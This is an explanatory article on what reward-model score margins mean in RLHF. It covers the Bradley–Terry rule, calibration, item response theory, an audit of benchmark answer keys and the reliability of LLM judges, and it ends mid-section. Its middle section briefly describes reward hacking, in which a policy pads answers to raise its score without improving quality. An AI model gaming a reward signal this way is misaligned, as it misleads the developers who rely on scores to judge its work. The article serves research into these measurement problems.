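# What Reward Models Encode at Intermediate Preference Margins

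## How comparisons become scores, and what a margin means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score, which is supposed to be higher the more people would like the answer. AI developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that adjusts a language model so that its answers get higher scores. The language model being trained is called the policy, and some authors call the reward model a preference model.

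The margin is the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Most reward models use a statistical rule that converts every margin into a probability that a person would prefer the first answer to the second. A margin near zero means a probability near 50 per cent, and a large one means near certainty. Intermediate margins correspond to probabilities of roughly 55 to 85 per cent, and it is far from obvious what property of the two answers, or of the people who judged them, produces a margin of that size.

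### From pairs of answers to a score

The data consists of prompts, each with two answers, usually from language models. A person or another AI model, called the annotator, picks the better answer. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first, and the prompt goes into the dataset with that answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers could ask annotators to grade each answer instead, but comparisons are often easier to make and more reliable, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

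Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the "chosen" answer was only preferred to the alternative it was compared with, and both answers may be wrong.

A reward model is normally an existing language model with an extra layer that converts its internal representation at the end of an answer into one number, the score. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, describes reward models that start from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model with about 70 billion parameters. A reward model scores each answer separately, and the margin between two answers is the difference between their scores.

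Once the reward model exists, it takes the place that a game or a physical environment occupies in other kinds of reinforcement learning. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy to increase

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score r of the policy's answers y to prompts x. The second is a penalty on how far the policy π has drifted from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before this stage, and β sets the size of the penalty. Best-of-n selection uses the same scores but takes less compute. It generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

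### The Bradley–Terry rule

The link between scores and choices comes from a 1952 model by Bradley and Terry, which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams from match results. Each contestant has a positive strength p, and contestant A beats contestant B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). If p = e^r, the rule becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any real number into a value between 0 and 1. To train the network, developers minimise the loss

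L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

averaged over all the pairs in the dataset. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one and grows without limit as the margin runs the wrong way. The table gives some values.

| Margin r_A − r_B | Probability that A is preferred | Odds | Loss if the annotator chose A | Loss if the annotator chose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
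| 0.2 | 55% | 1.2 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6 to 1 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 1.7 | 85% | 5.5 to 1 | 0.17 | 1.87 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 55 to 1 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Intermediate margins therefore run from about 0.2 to about 1.7.

This probability can describe either disagreement among annotators or inconsistency in one annotator's choices. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give assumptions under which the formula holds. Each answer has a fixed true value, and each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each answer and always picks the one with the higher total. Across the population, the differences in bias follow a logistic distribution. A margin of 1 then means that about 73 of 100 randomly drawn annotators would pick A, and that each would make the same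 choice if asked again. They add that the same formula follows if the randomness lies in the act of comparison instead, so that a single annotator shown the pair 100 times would pick A about 73 times. The two cases can't be told apart from the margin alone. The logistic distribution is also a choice. Normally distributed biases lead to Thurstone's rule instead, and Lambert calls Bradley–Terry a useful approximation and "not a law of nature".

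A reward model is calibrated when the probabilities its margins imply match the shares of people who prefer each answer. Among pairs with a margin of 0.5, people should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 62 per cent of the time. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on AI judges, defines the target as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer a given answer.

The percentages in the table are trustworthy only for a calibrated model. If a developer multiplies every score by three, all rankings stay the same, but a margin of 0.5 becomes 1.5 and the implied probability rises from 62 to 82 per cent. For many purposes this does no harm, since picking the best of several answers requires only the right order. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model need not get the probabilities right at all. Interpreting the margins, though, requires correcting the scale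 first. *WildReward* (2026) does so by passing each margin m through σ(a·m + b), with a and b fitted on half of the pairs in a benchmark. On the other half, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.76 percentage points. Because that benchmark marks one answer in each pair as better, the check compares confidence with correctness, not with the share of people who prefer each answer.

### Scores without a zero point

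The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If a reward model gives two answers to one prompt the scores 3 and 2, and two answers to another prompt the scores −4 and −5, the margin is 1 in both cases. The implied probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred is therefore 73 per cent for both prompts. Adding 7 to both scores for the second prompt would make them 3 and 2 without changing the loss.

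Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, give the general form. Let c(x) be any quantity that depends only on the prompt x, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two answers to the same prompt, c(x) cancels in the subtraction, so r and r′ have the same losses, rankings and pairwise accuracy. c(x) also has no effect on policy training, because it adds the same amount to every policy's average score. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) reaches the same result from the gradients. A pairwise loss does not directly move the general level of scores for a prompt, which shifts only as a side effect of changes in the differences.

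For a model of this kind, "the middle of the score range" therefore has no fixed meaning across prompts. A score of 2 might belong to the best answer to one prompt and the worst answer to another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that only the gap between two Bradley–Terry scores corresponds to a probability. Comparing scores across subjects can be harder still. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) observe in *ResponseRank* that if the training data compare poems only with poems and code only with code, nothing in the data establishes how a poem's score compares with a program's.

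In practice, the general level of scores varies considerably from prompt to prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the share of score variation that lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. On the public dataset HelpSteer2, this share was 34 to 64 per cent for six reward models and about zero for the human ratings. The pairwise loss cannot fully explain this, since three of the six models were trained on ratings of single answers. Some of the variation between prompts is also informative. On the older HelpSteer dataset, where human ratings do differ between prompts, the researchers subtracted a per-prompt average from the scores and then kept the top 30 per cent of answers across all prompts. These answers were worse than those selected by raw scores, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Still, raw scores do not carry over well between datasets.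 For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30 per cent of the answers on one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 46 to 60 per cent on HelpSteer2.

A bounded scale is a different instrument. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had at least three annotators rate each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes, and trained a network to predict the ratings by minimising the squared error. A constant of 7 would ruin such a model, because every prediction would then miss its rating by a wide margin. The middle of the scale also means something: a 2 out of 4, or a 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, is a middling grade by the standard of the annotators' instructions. The same goes for a rubric score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 might mean that the answer meets half of the listed criteria. (The midpoint need not be typical. The average helpfulness rating in HelpSteer2 was 2.87.)

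An intermediate margin describes a pair of answers, so it doesn't imply that either answer would get a middling grade. Two excellent answers can have a margin of 0.5, and so can two terrible ones. A one-point gap between two ratings also can't be read as a 73 per cent probability that people would prefer the higher-rated answer, because training with a squared-error loss did not fit the ratings to people's choices between answers.

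### How strength comes out of yes-or-no labels

A binary label records which answer won but not by how much. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of someone who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These choices don't show which preference is stronger. Annotators often rate strength too, on a 5-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", or on an 8-point scale without a tie. Lambert notes that developers have commonly reduced these ratings to a binary signal before training. Some researchers have built loss functions that use the ratings, including Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Binary Preferences*.

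With enough labels on the same pair, we could recover the strength of a preference by counting. If seven of ten annotators chose A, the loss would be lowest at a margin of log(7/3), or about 0.85, which implies exactly a 70 per cent chance that A is preferred. Reward modelling rarely has that many labels per pair. Sun and colleagues contrast it with public leaderboards that rank chatbots by pairwise votes. One leaderboard collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model, whereas an answer in a reward model's training data typically appears in only one comparison. For a single pair with one label, considered in isolation, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the best-fitting margin is infinite.

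Margins stay finite because the network cannot treat each pair in isolation. A very crude network might detect only whether an answer contains a worked example. If its training data include 1,000 pairs in which only one answer has a worked example, and annotators chose that answer 620 times, the loss is lowest when all 1,000 pairs get a margin of log(620/380), or about 0.5. The example may have made the choice easy in some of those pairs and been useless padding in others. A real network detects far more features, but its margin for a pair still reflects how annotators chose in other pairs that it represents in a similar way.

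Kaufmann and colleagues tested how much preference strength a model can recover this way. They generated artificial items with known values, trained small networks on 50 comparisons at a time, and measured the correlation between the true and learned sizes of the gaps. In one condition the better item always won, so the labels showed only which item was better. Networks trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss still reached an average correlation of 0.53 over 100 runs. When training also used simulated response times, on the assumption that people decide faster when their preference is strong, the correlation rose to 0.67. Generalisation across pairs evidently recovers some of the missing information, but a toy problem with 20 numerical attributes per item is weak evidence about how much it recovers for written answers.

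### Three readings, and a separate question about training

The 620 to 380 split could have arisen in different ways. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that preference labels are not ground truth, because annotators judge under time pressure, the comparisons may be ambiguous, reasonable annotators may disagree, and some annotators reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Each of these problems is a possible explanation for the intermediate margin.

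The margin may reflect ambiguity, where the pair gives a careful rater no clear reason to prefer either answer. It may reflect rater disagreement, where different raters hold stable and opposed preferences about the same pair and the margin is a compromise between them. Or it may reflect a spurious stylistic cue, such as length, lists or jargon, that moves the score without making the answer better. The Bradley–Terry rule does not exclude such cues. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that a scalar score can perfectly fit a consistent habit of favouring familiar formats. Since the margin is one number in all these cases, telling them apart takes further data, such as many raters' responses to many pairs, which researchers can analyse with item response theory (the statistics of test questions and test takers).

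A policy trained against the scores can engage in reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. For example, it may learn to pad its answers because the reward model gives long ones higher scores. This is possible because a reward model is only a proxy for people's preferences, fitted to a limited set of comparisons. Where in the range of scores reward hacking occurs is open to dispute. A policy might gain from many small score differences that correspond to no real difference in quality, or mainly from unusual answers that the reward model wrongly places at the very top.

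## Item response theory applied to reward models and judges

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing. It starts from a table with a row for each respondent and a column for each item. Each cell records whether the respondent gave the keyed answer, the one marked as correct. Statisticians use this table to estimate the respondents' abilities and the items' properties together. For preference pairs, such a table contains more information than the margins do, because it also shows which respondents chose which answer.

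### From one parameter to four

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest model of this family in 1960. It gives each respondent an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and sets

P(keyed answer) = σ(θ − b),

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry rule. A respondent whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of giving the keyed answer, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73 per cent chance.

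The Rasch model is the Bradley–Terry rule with a person of strength e^θ and a question of strength e^b as the two contestants. A correct answer counts as a win for the person, and a wrong answer counts as a win for the question. The only difference is that Bradley–Terry can compare any two contestants, while a test only pairs people with questions. Like reward-model scores, the Rasch scale has no natural zero.

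*From Approximation to Emergence* describes training a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences. Fitting a Rasch model is also logistic regression, but on the differences between abilities and difficulties. In reward modelling, both terms in the difference belong to answers, and the pair has no parameter of its own. The model can therefore represent a pair's peculiarities, such as being unusually hard to judge, only through the margin.

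The two-parameter model gives each item a second property, its discrimination a:

P(keyed answer) = σ(a(θ − b)).

Discrimination controls how steeply the probability rises with ability, and the slope at θ = b is a/4. Perrett (2026) describes the two extremes in *Measurement Induced Confounding*, a paper on causal inference in the social sciences. When a = 0, every respondent has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, so the item provides no information about ability. As a grows without limit, the curve turns into a step, where everyone whose ability is above the item's difficulty answers correctly and everyone below it fails. The Rasch model is the special case in which a = 1 for every item. Rescaling a reward model's scores multiplies every margin by the same factor, whereas discrimination sets the scale separately for each item.

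The four-parameter model adds a floor c and a ceiling d:

P(keyed answer) = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

The floor c allows for guessing, so it is about 0.5 for a choice between two answers and 0.25 for a question with four options. The ceiling d is the probability that an arbitrarily able respondent gives the keyed answer. Psychometricians introduced it to allow for careless slips by strong candidates. The difficulty b is now the ability at which the probability is halfway between floor and ceiling. With c = 0.5 and d = 1, a respondent at θ = b picks the keyed answer 75 per cent of the time.

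These models usually assume that one ability drives all the responses, that more of it never makes the keyed answer less likely, and that respondents of equal ability answer each item independently of the others. The single-ability assumption is especially doubtful for preferences, because some people may like short answers and others long ones without either group being more able.

### Different ways to reach 60 per cent

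Some items reveal more about a respondent than others. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which for a single yes-or-no response is the squared slope of the probability curve divided by the variance of the response. In the two-parameter model the slope is aP(1 − P) and the variance is P(1 − P), so the information is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

A respondent who answers n items with information I yields an ability estimate with a standard error of roughly 1/√(nI).

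Suppose a reward model has about a 60 per cent chance of choosing the keyed answer in each of three pairs. All three pairs have a floor of zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Pair | a | θ − b | Ceiling | Chance with one unit less ability | Chance at present | Chance with one unit more ability | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp pair near its threshold | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 17% | 60% | 92% | 0.96 |
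| Flat pair | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 55% | 60% | 65% | 0.0096 |
| Sharp pair with a low ceiling | 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 59% | 60% | 60% | 0.00004 |

For the sharp pair near its threshold and for the flat pair, a(θ − b) is 0.4, so the probabilities are identical, but the sharp pair provides a hundred times as much information about the reward model's ability. Estimating that ability with a standard error of 0.2 would take 26 sharp pairs or about 2,600 flat ones. In the sharp pair, one answer is better in a way that slightly abler judges reliably detect, and this judge is near the threshold for detecting it. On the flat pair, good and bad judges choose almost alike, so their choices are poor evidence of both their ability and which answer is better.

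A margin of 0.4 corresponds to the product a(θ − b), which doesn't determine the discrimination a and the gap θ − b between ability and difficulty separately. The pairs with this margin differ only in how respondents of lower or higher ability would score them, so telling them apart requires data from other respondents.

*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this formula to choose test questions for 18 language models. In three subject areas, the most informative tenth of the questions ranked the models almost exactly as the full set did, with rank correlations of at least 0.95. One coding problem had a fitted discrimination of 72.7, and only the five strongest models solved it. Another, which all 18 models failed, contributed nothing to the ranking.

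The pair with the low ceiling needs the fourth parameter, which sets the curve's upper limit. At the lower end of the scale, ability strongly affects the chance of choosing the keyed answer, which falls to 7 per cent one unit below the threshold. Higher up, the chance levels off at 60 per cent, and a better judge would not raise it. The probability is intermediate because even the most able respondents do not all choose the keyed answer.

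Able respondents may fail to converge on the keyed answer for several reasons. The key may be wrong, two answers may be equally good candidates for the best, or the item may be too hard even for the strongest respondents. A low ceiling, like a margin, does not show whether able respondents disagree with one another or each choose inconsistently. To distinguish rater disagreement from this kind of ambiguity, researchers have to show the same respondent the same pair more than once.

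### Who responds, and to what

In IRT, the respondents can be AI models and the items preference pairs, with the annotator's choice as the key. Ability is then skill at picking the answers that annotators chose, and a pair's discrimination is how strongly agreement with its key rises with ability. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used test questions as the items instead, fitting IRT models to the responses of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the variation between models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A single ability score would have combined these factors, and it may well combine separate factors in preference pairs too, since they mix safety with accuracy and taste.

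One can also treat the answers themselves as respondents, so that θ becomes the quality of an answer. The items can be criteria in a rubric, as in the training method in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026), or different wordings of the prompt given to an AI judge. An item is difficult if an answer has to be very good to pass it. Another term can represent the rater, so that a harsh rater lowers every answer's chance of passing.

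*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) uses a more unusual setup, in which each item is a question paired with a plan for solving it, and the respondents are people and models who try to solve the question with that plan. If a question is easier with plan A than with plan B, after adjusting for the respondents' skill, plan A is more helpful. The difficulty parameter therefore measures how much a plan helps its users without relying on anyone's opinion of it. The researchers could then compare helpfulness with the preferences of six reward models.

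Stylistic cues cause problems for all of these arrangements. Psychometricians test for differential item functioning, in which two groups of equal ability respond differently to the same item. This test could expose a pair on which length sways some judges but not others. It would fail if nearly all the judges were biased toward length and the keys had the same bias. The judges that followed the cue most consistently would then match the most keys and receive the highest ability estimates, and the pairs decided by the cue would receive high discrimination estimates. High discrimination therefore shows that a pair measures whatever the panel and the keys have in common, which may not be quality.

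### An audit of benchmark labels

The largest application of these ideas to preference pairs is a search for errors in benchmark answer keys. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the choices of 114 models, six of them reward models, on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks test judges and reward models on preferences: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The other three contain multiple-choice questions with factual answers: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and multiple-choice versions of the mathematics sets MATH and GSM8K. The chat models chose one option for each item, while the reward models scored every option.

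Land and Bikel removed 137 items on which the models' most common response was a tie or invalid, and 1,685 on which all the generative models gave the same answer, since an item without variation provides no information about ability. They then fitted the four-parameter model in two stages. They first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which success correlated with performance on the rest of the same subset, then held those abilities fixed and fitted a separate curve to each of the 19,164 remaining items.

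The fitted ceilings were a poor guide to which items had low ceilings. Most were at an extreme, with 12,357 above 0.999 and 151 below 0.001, so they could not be used to rank the items within either group. The fit could also be misleading. For one mislabelled item from RewardBench 2, it gave a ceiling of 0.73, although a curve that fell with ability matched the responses better. A fitted ceiling of 0.73 is therefore weak evidence that 73 per cent of able judges accept the key, and intermediate ceilings should be interpreted cautiously as measures of rater disagreement.

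Land and Bikel instead fitted each item twice more, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0, and compared how well the two curves explained the responses:

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1),

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per respondent. With a ceiling of 1, abler models match the key more often. With a ceiling of 0, the curve starts at the floor and falls, so abler models match the key less often. A positive Δℓ means that the falling curve fits better and the key is suspect.

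This was the case for 874 items, about 5 per cent of those fitted. Among the 200 with the highest values, 95 per cent had wrong labels. That figure leaves out items on which both answers were acceptable. When Land and Bikel counted those as faulty, 81 per cent of the 874 flagged items were faulty, against 3 per cent of the others. Ranking the items without IRT, by how often the ten most able models rejected the key, did nearly as well, with 91.5 per cent precision in the top 200. The forced-ceiling method did better further down the list and does not depend on an arbitrary choice of ten models.

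GPT-5.4 supplied the labels behind these percentages. For each item, it read up to three models' arguments for the key and up to three for the strongest alternative, then classified the key as correct, wrong or a matter of taste. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 respondents, but removing it barely changed the ranking (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.999), so the method does not depend on its particular responses. It could still share mistakes with the other strong models, and Δℓ measures agreement between strong models. Land and Bikel checked every item with a Δℓ above 0.05 by hand, except those from GPQA. They found that GPT-5.4 caught many real errors but sometimes endorsed a key where "matter of taste" would have been more accurate.

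GPQA shows how the method can go wrong. Experts wrote its questions and two other experts validated each answer, so Land and Bikel assumed that its answer keys were right. But six of its 165 items had a positive Δℓ. Weak models answered these items more or less at random, while strong models converged on a plausible wrong option. In a table of responses, this pattern looks the same as a wrong key.

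Land and Bikel traced the bad labels to three sources:

- Mechanical rules for building the benchmark. Some rules mark an answer as correct because it meets a formal condition, even if the other answer serves the user better. In the hard version of RM-Bench, the keyed answer is concise and the rejected one is longer, formatted and supposed to contain an error. Sometimes the concise answer is too short to be of use. One user asks for a recipe and the keyed answer is a one-sentence description of the dish, while the rejected answer lists the ingredients with quantities and the steps. In the hard chat subset, 32 per cent of the fitted items had a positive Δℓ.
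- Errors copied from older datasets. GSM8K asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The answer is 240, but the key says 150, and the multiple-choice version inherited the mistake without even offering 240 as an option.
- Items without a single best answer. In one RM-Bench pair, both answers contain exactly the same line of working code and differ only in the surrounding explanation.

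The pairs in the last group are ambiguous in the sense used here. They clustered towards the bottom of the flagged list, where the two forced curves explain the responses about equally well. Land and Bikel say that such pairs may be usable in training, where noise averages out over many examples, but make poor test items.

They also estimated each model's ability separately on every subset to see whether reward models have particular strengths. All six reward models did better than their own average on preference benchmarks, especially RewardBench 2 and the safety part of RM-Bench, and worse on the GSM8K and MATH questions. The deviations were typically 0.2 to 0.5, on a scale where the standard deviation across models is about 1.

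In the abstract, Land and Bikel describe this as reward models specialising in "stylistic preference over factual knowledge", a stronger claim than their analysis supports. RewardBench 2 has subsets on factual accuracy, mathematics and following precise instructions, and RM-Bench includes code and mathematics, so doing well on them is not the same as being good at style. The factual benchmarks also use an unfamiliar format, since a reward model has to score a bare option such as "20" as if it were a chat reply. Elsewhere in the paper they write of "format-specific specialization", which fits the evidence better. To show that style was responsible, they would have needed to compare reward models on pairs that differ only in style and on pairs that differ only in substance.

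One of the six, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, ranks high on RewardBench 2. It matched the answer key on 78 per cent of the preference items flagged as mislabelled, against 38 per cent for its peers. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs from public preference datasets. That training data may have included some benchmark items or close variants, or the developers may have tuned the model to the benchmarks. They have not released the data, so Land and Bikel treat the result as a reason to investigate rather than proof of contamination.

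The other reward models showed no general tendency to agree with bad keys, but this does not rule out stylistic bias. Many of the bad keys in RM-Bench favour a terse answer over a detailed one, so a reward model that simply scores longer, more heavily formatted answers higher would also disagree with those keys, and would appear to have detected the errors.

In the audit, Land and Bikel recorded only whether a reward model gave its highest score to the keyed answer, so a win by 0.01 counts the same as a win by 5. The results show which pairs have dubious labels and which kinds of pair reward models judge well, but not what distinguishes a pair with a margin of 0.5 from a pair with a margin of 3.

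### Judges that grade on a scale

LLM judges often give marks, say from 1 to 5, and a model for right and wrong answers does not fit such data. The graded response model handles them by giving each item one threshold per step of the scale:

P(mark of at least k) = σ(α(θ − β_k)).

Here θ is the quality of the answer, α is the discrimination, and β_k is the quality at which a mark of k or higher becomes more likely than not. A middle mark of 3 means the answer's quality probably lies between β_3 and β_4.

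In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) applied this model to seven judges, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The items were four versions of the same grading prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. A reliable judge should give much the same grades with all four. The judges graded summaries, dialogue, chatbot answers from HelpSteer2 and generated images, each on several criteria.

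Two statistics describe how stable a judge is. Prompt consistency measures how much the spread of estimated quality among answers with the same mark differs across the four prompts. Choi and colleagues accept a coefficient of variation of up to 0.10. Marginal reliability is the share of the variance in estimated quality that comes from differences between answers rather than uncertainty in the estimates, and the minimum is 0.7.

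No judge met both standards on every criterion. On the HelpSteer2 answers, GPT-4o met both for helpfulness (0.08 and 0.84) and verbosity, and Gemini 2.5 Flash met both for helpfulness and correctness. For coherence, all seven judges had reliability below the threshold, between 0.40 and 0.68. Judges of images had high reliability, from 0.80 to 0.96, but were very sensitive to prompt wording. On text, though not on images, larger models tended to be more stable than smaller ones from the same family.

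Choi and colleagues then varied the grading instructions for dialogue. More detailed instructions made most judges more consistent across prompts but hardly raised their reliability. Replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised reliability to at least 0.90 on the three criteria they tested, and a seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further. Part of the improvement is expected, because a mark out of five can carry more information about θ than a mark out of three.

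Choi and colleagues also compared the judges with human annotators, measuring the distance between the typical estimated qualities of the answers with the highest and lowest marks. For helpfulness on HelpSteer2, this distance was 1.6 to 1.9 times as large for the AI judges as for people, and most other criteria showed the same pattern. They conclude that the judges perceive wider differences in quality than people do. Another possible explanation is that human marks are noisier, since noise pulls the estimated qualities towards the middle.

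θ may measure more than quality, because it captures whatever the judge responds to in all four nearly identical prompts. A judge that gave long answers high marks under every wording would have excellent consistency and reliability, but its "quality" estimates would partly measure length. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out biases towards verbosity and towards a judge's own writing, and suggest using differential item functioning to include them. They also restrict the method to marks on a scale and leave pairwise comparisons to future work. The study therefore bears on the reliability of middling grades rather than intermediate margins.

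### The missing study of reward-model margins

No published study appears to have fitted an item response model to a reward model's margins to find out what intermediate margins mean. *DualEval* comes closest. To rank language models, Li and colleagues combined the models' results on tests that have correct answers with their responses to open-ended prompts. They scored the open-ended responses with a reward model that the leaderboard company Arena had trained on more than five million human preference pairs. They standardised these scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, giving z, and converted the gap between two models' scores on the same prompt into a target probability, σ(z_A − z_B). They then fitted an ability for each language model, and a difficulty and a discrimination for each prompt, to those targets.

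This procedure treats an intermediate gap as an intermediate strength of preference and never tests that interpretation. The standardisation also changes the strengths, since a gap of one standard deviation becomes a 73 per cent preference whatever probability the original scores implied. Li and colleagues report an average error of 0.01 to 0.03 between the fitted probabilities and the targets. But the reward model produced the targets, so the small error shows agreement with the reward model, not with the share of people who prefer each response. They also discarded the 15 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps as ties. In an experiment on coding prompts, keeping those pairs barely changed accuracy on other pairs (77.7 per cent against 77.8).

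Li and colleagues estimated discrimination for each prompt, so their estimates can't show whether a particular pair of answers is flat or merely close to a threshold. Continuous scores also seem not to separate difficulty from discrimination cleanly. The two had no consistent relationship on the tests with correct answers, but on the open-ended prompts, harder items tended to have higher discrimination in all four subject areas, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.73. Li and colleagues attribute this to the way reward scores feed into both parameters.

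A direct study would need margins from many reward models on the same pairs, and six would be too few. When Land and Bikel cut their panel from 114 models to seven, precision among the top 100 flagged items fell from 98 to 71 per cent, below the 75 per cent they got by counting disagreements with the answer key. Reward models that share a base model or training data would also not be fully independent respondents.

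Li and colleagues repeated their analysis with a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, in place of Arena's. On everyday prompts, where no tests with correct answers anchored the scale, the two rankings of the 18 language models correlated at only 0.25. The public model picked the human favourite in 60 per cent of these comparisons, against 74 per cent for Arena's, which probably accounts for some of the divergence. Still, the score gaps evidently depend heavily on which reward model produced them, and a fit to one reward model's gaps cannot separate that model's peculiarities from the properties of the answers.

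## The view that intermediate margins measure how close two answers are

The simplest reading of an intermediate margin is that the two answers are almost equally good. People notice the difference often enough to favour one answer, but not every time. Lambert describes preferences under the Bradley–Terry model as a noisy reflection of each answer's latent strength, and the noise matters most when the gap is small.

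If careful raters choose answer A over answer B 60 per cent of the time, the expected loss is lowest when the margin reproduces this split, at about 0.4. That margin is then the correct output for a pair this hard to rank. More data or a bigger network would not justify a larger one, because the uncertainty lies in the raters' choices. *Judging with Confidence* makes a similar point about AI judges. If people are split on some pairs, a judge that always names a winner does strictly worse than one that reports the true share, under any scoring rule that gives the best expected score only to the true probability.

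The argument works only if reward models' probabilities match people's choices and people split because the answers are close. There is some good evidence that the probabilities can match, but it is much harder to establish why people split.

### Predicted and observed choice rates

The classic calibration curve comes from Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' choices between two chatbot answers. They grouped test pairs by margin and measured how often the crowdworker had chosen the higher-scoring answer. For models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, these rates followed the logistic curve very closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident,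 meaning people chose the higher-scoring answer more often than the margins implied.

They also found that accuracy fell when both answers had high scores. One of their explanations is that two high-quality answers tend to have similar scores and are harder to tell apart, as the closeness view predicts. But they add that the training data contained few very good answers, and that ranking sophisticated answers may take more capability. Both are limits of the reward model, and a more capable one might rank the same pairs easily.

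Recent calibration checks tend to use answer keys instead of people's choices, as *WildReward* did. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) examined the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each prompt in that benchmark has one correct answer and three wrong ones. The researchers converted the four answers' scores into probabilities of being the best answer, sorted these into ten bins, and compared the average probability in each bin with the share of correct answers. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for safety and for staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that correctness is more gradual in the first two areas, whereas a small error can ruin a calculation. Two mathematical answers can therefore differ greatly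 in quality even when their wording is nearly identical.

This is weak evidence about choice rates. The appendix also leaves out the exponentials that the Bradley–Terry rule requires, defining each probability as a raw score divided by the sum of the four raw scores. If the calculation followed that formula, it did not test the probabilities that the margins imply.

Calibration on one set of pairs also doesn't guarantee calibration on another. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) explains this for AI judges. Bai and colleagues limit their claim to pairs like those in the training data. In one pair they wrote by hand, a user asks how US presidential elections work. Their reward models strongly preferred a detailed explanation containing subtle errors to an answer that admitted ignorance and suggested a web search.

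A perfect calibration curve would not prove that margins measure closeness, because calibration is an average over pairs. Suppose 100 pairs have a margin of 0.4. The model is calibrated if people split 60 to 40 in favour of the higher-scoring answer on every pair. It is equally calibrated if everyone prefers the higher-scoring answer in 60 pairs and the lower-scoring one in the other 40. In the second case, none of the pairs is close, and the margin doesn't distinguish the pairs the model ranked correctly from those it ranked incorrectly. Thies and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a 30 per cent chance of rain on two types of day, when it rains on 20 per cent of one type and 40 per cent of the other. Researchers need several people's judgements of each pair to rule out this kind of averaging.

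### Many valid answers, and answers that match

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) collected judgements of this kind in *Beyond the Binary* and distinguished two reasons why people may not agree on the better answer. A prompt such as a request for a birthday present idea may have many valid answers. Or the two answers may be indistinguishable because one paraphrases the other, which can happen even when the prompt has a single correct answer. Paraphrases are the clearest case of ambiguity, since a careful rater has no reason to prefer either. When a prompt has many valid answers, each rater may have a firm favourite, so these pairs may also involve rater disagreement.

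The test used 150 pairs, 25 from each of six preference datasets, and a public reward model built on DeBERTa-V3, a small language model. Three annotators sorted the pairs into categories and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. Padmakumar and colleagues compared the average estimate with the reward model's prediction.

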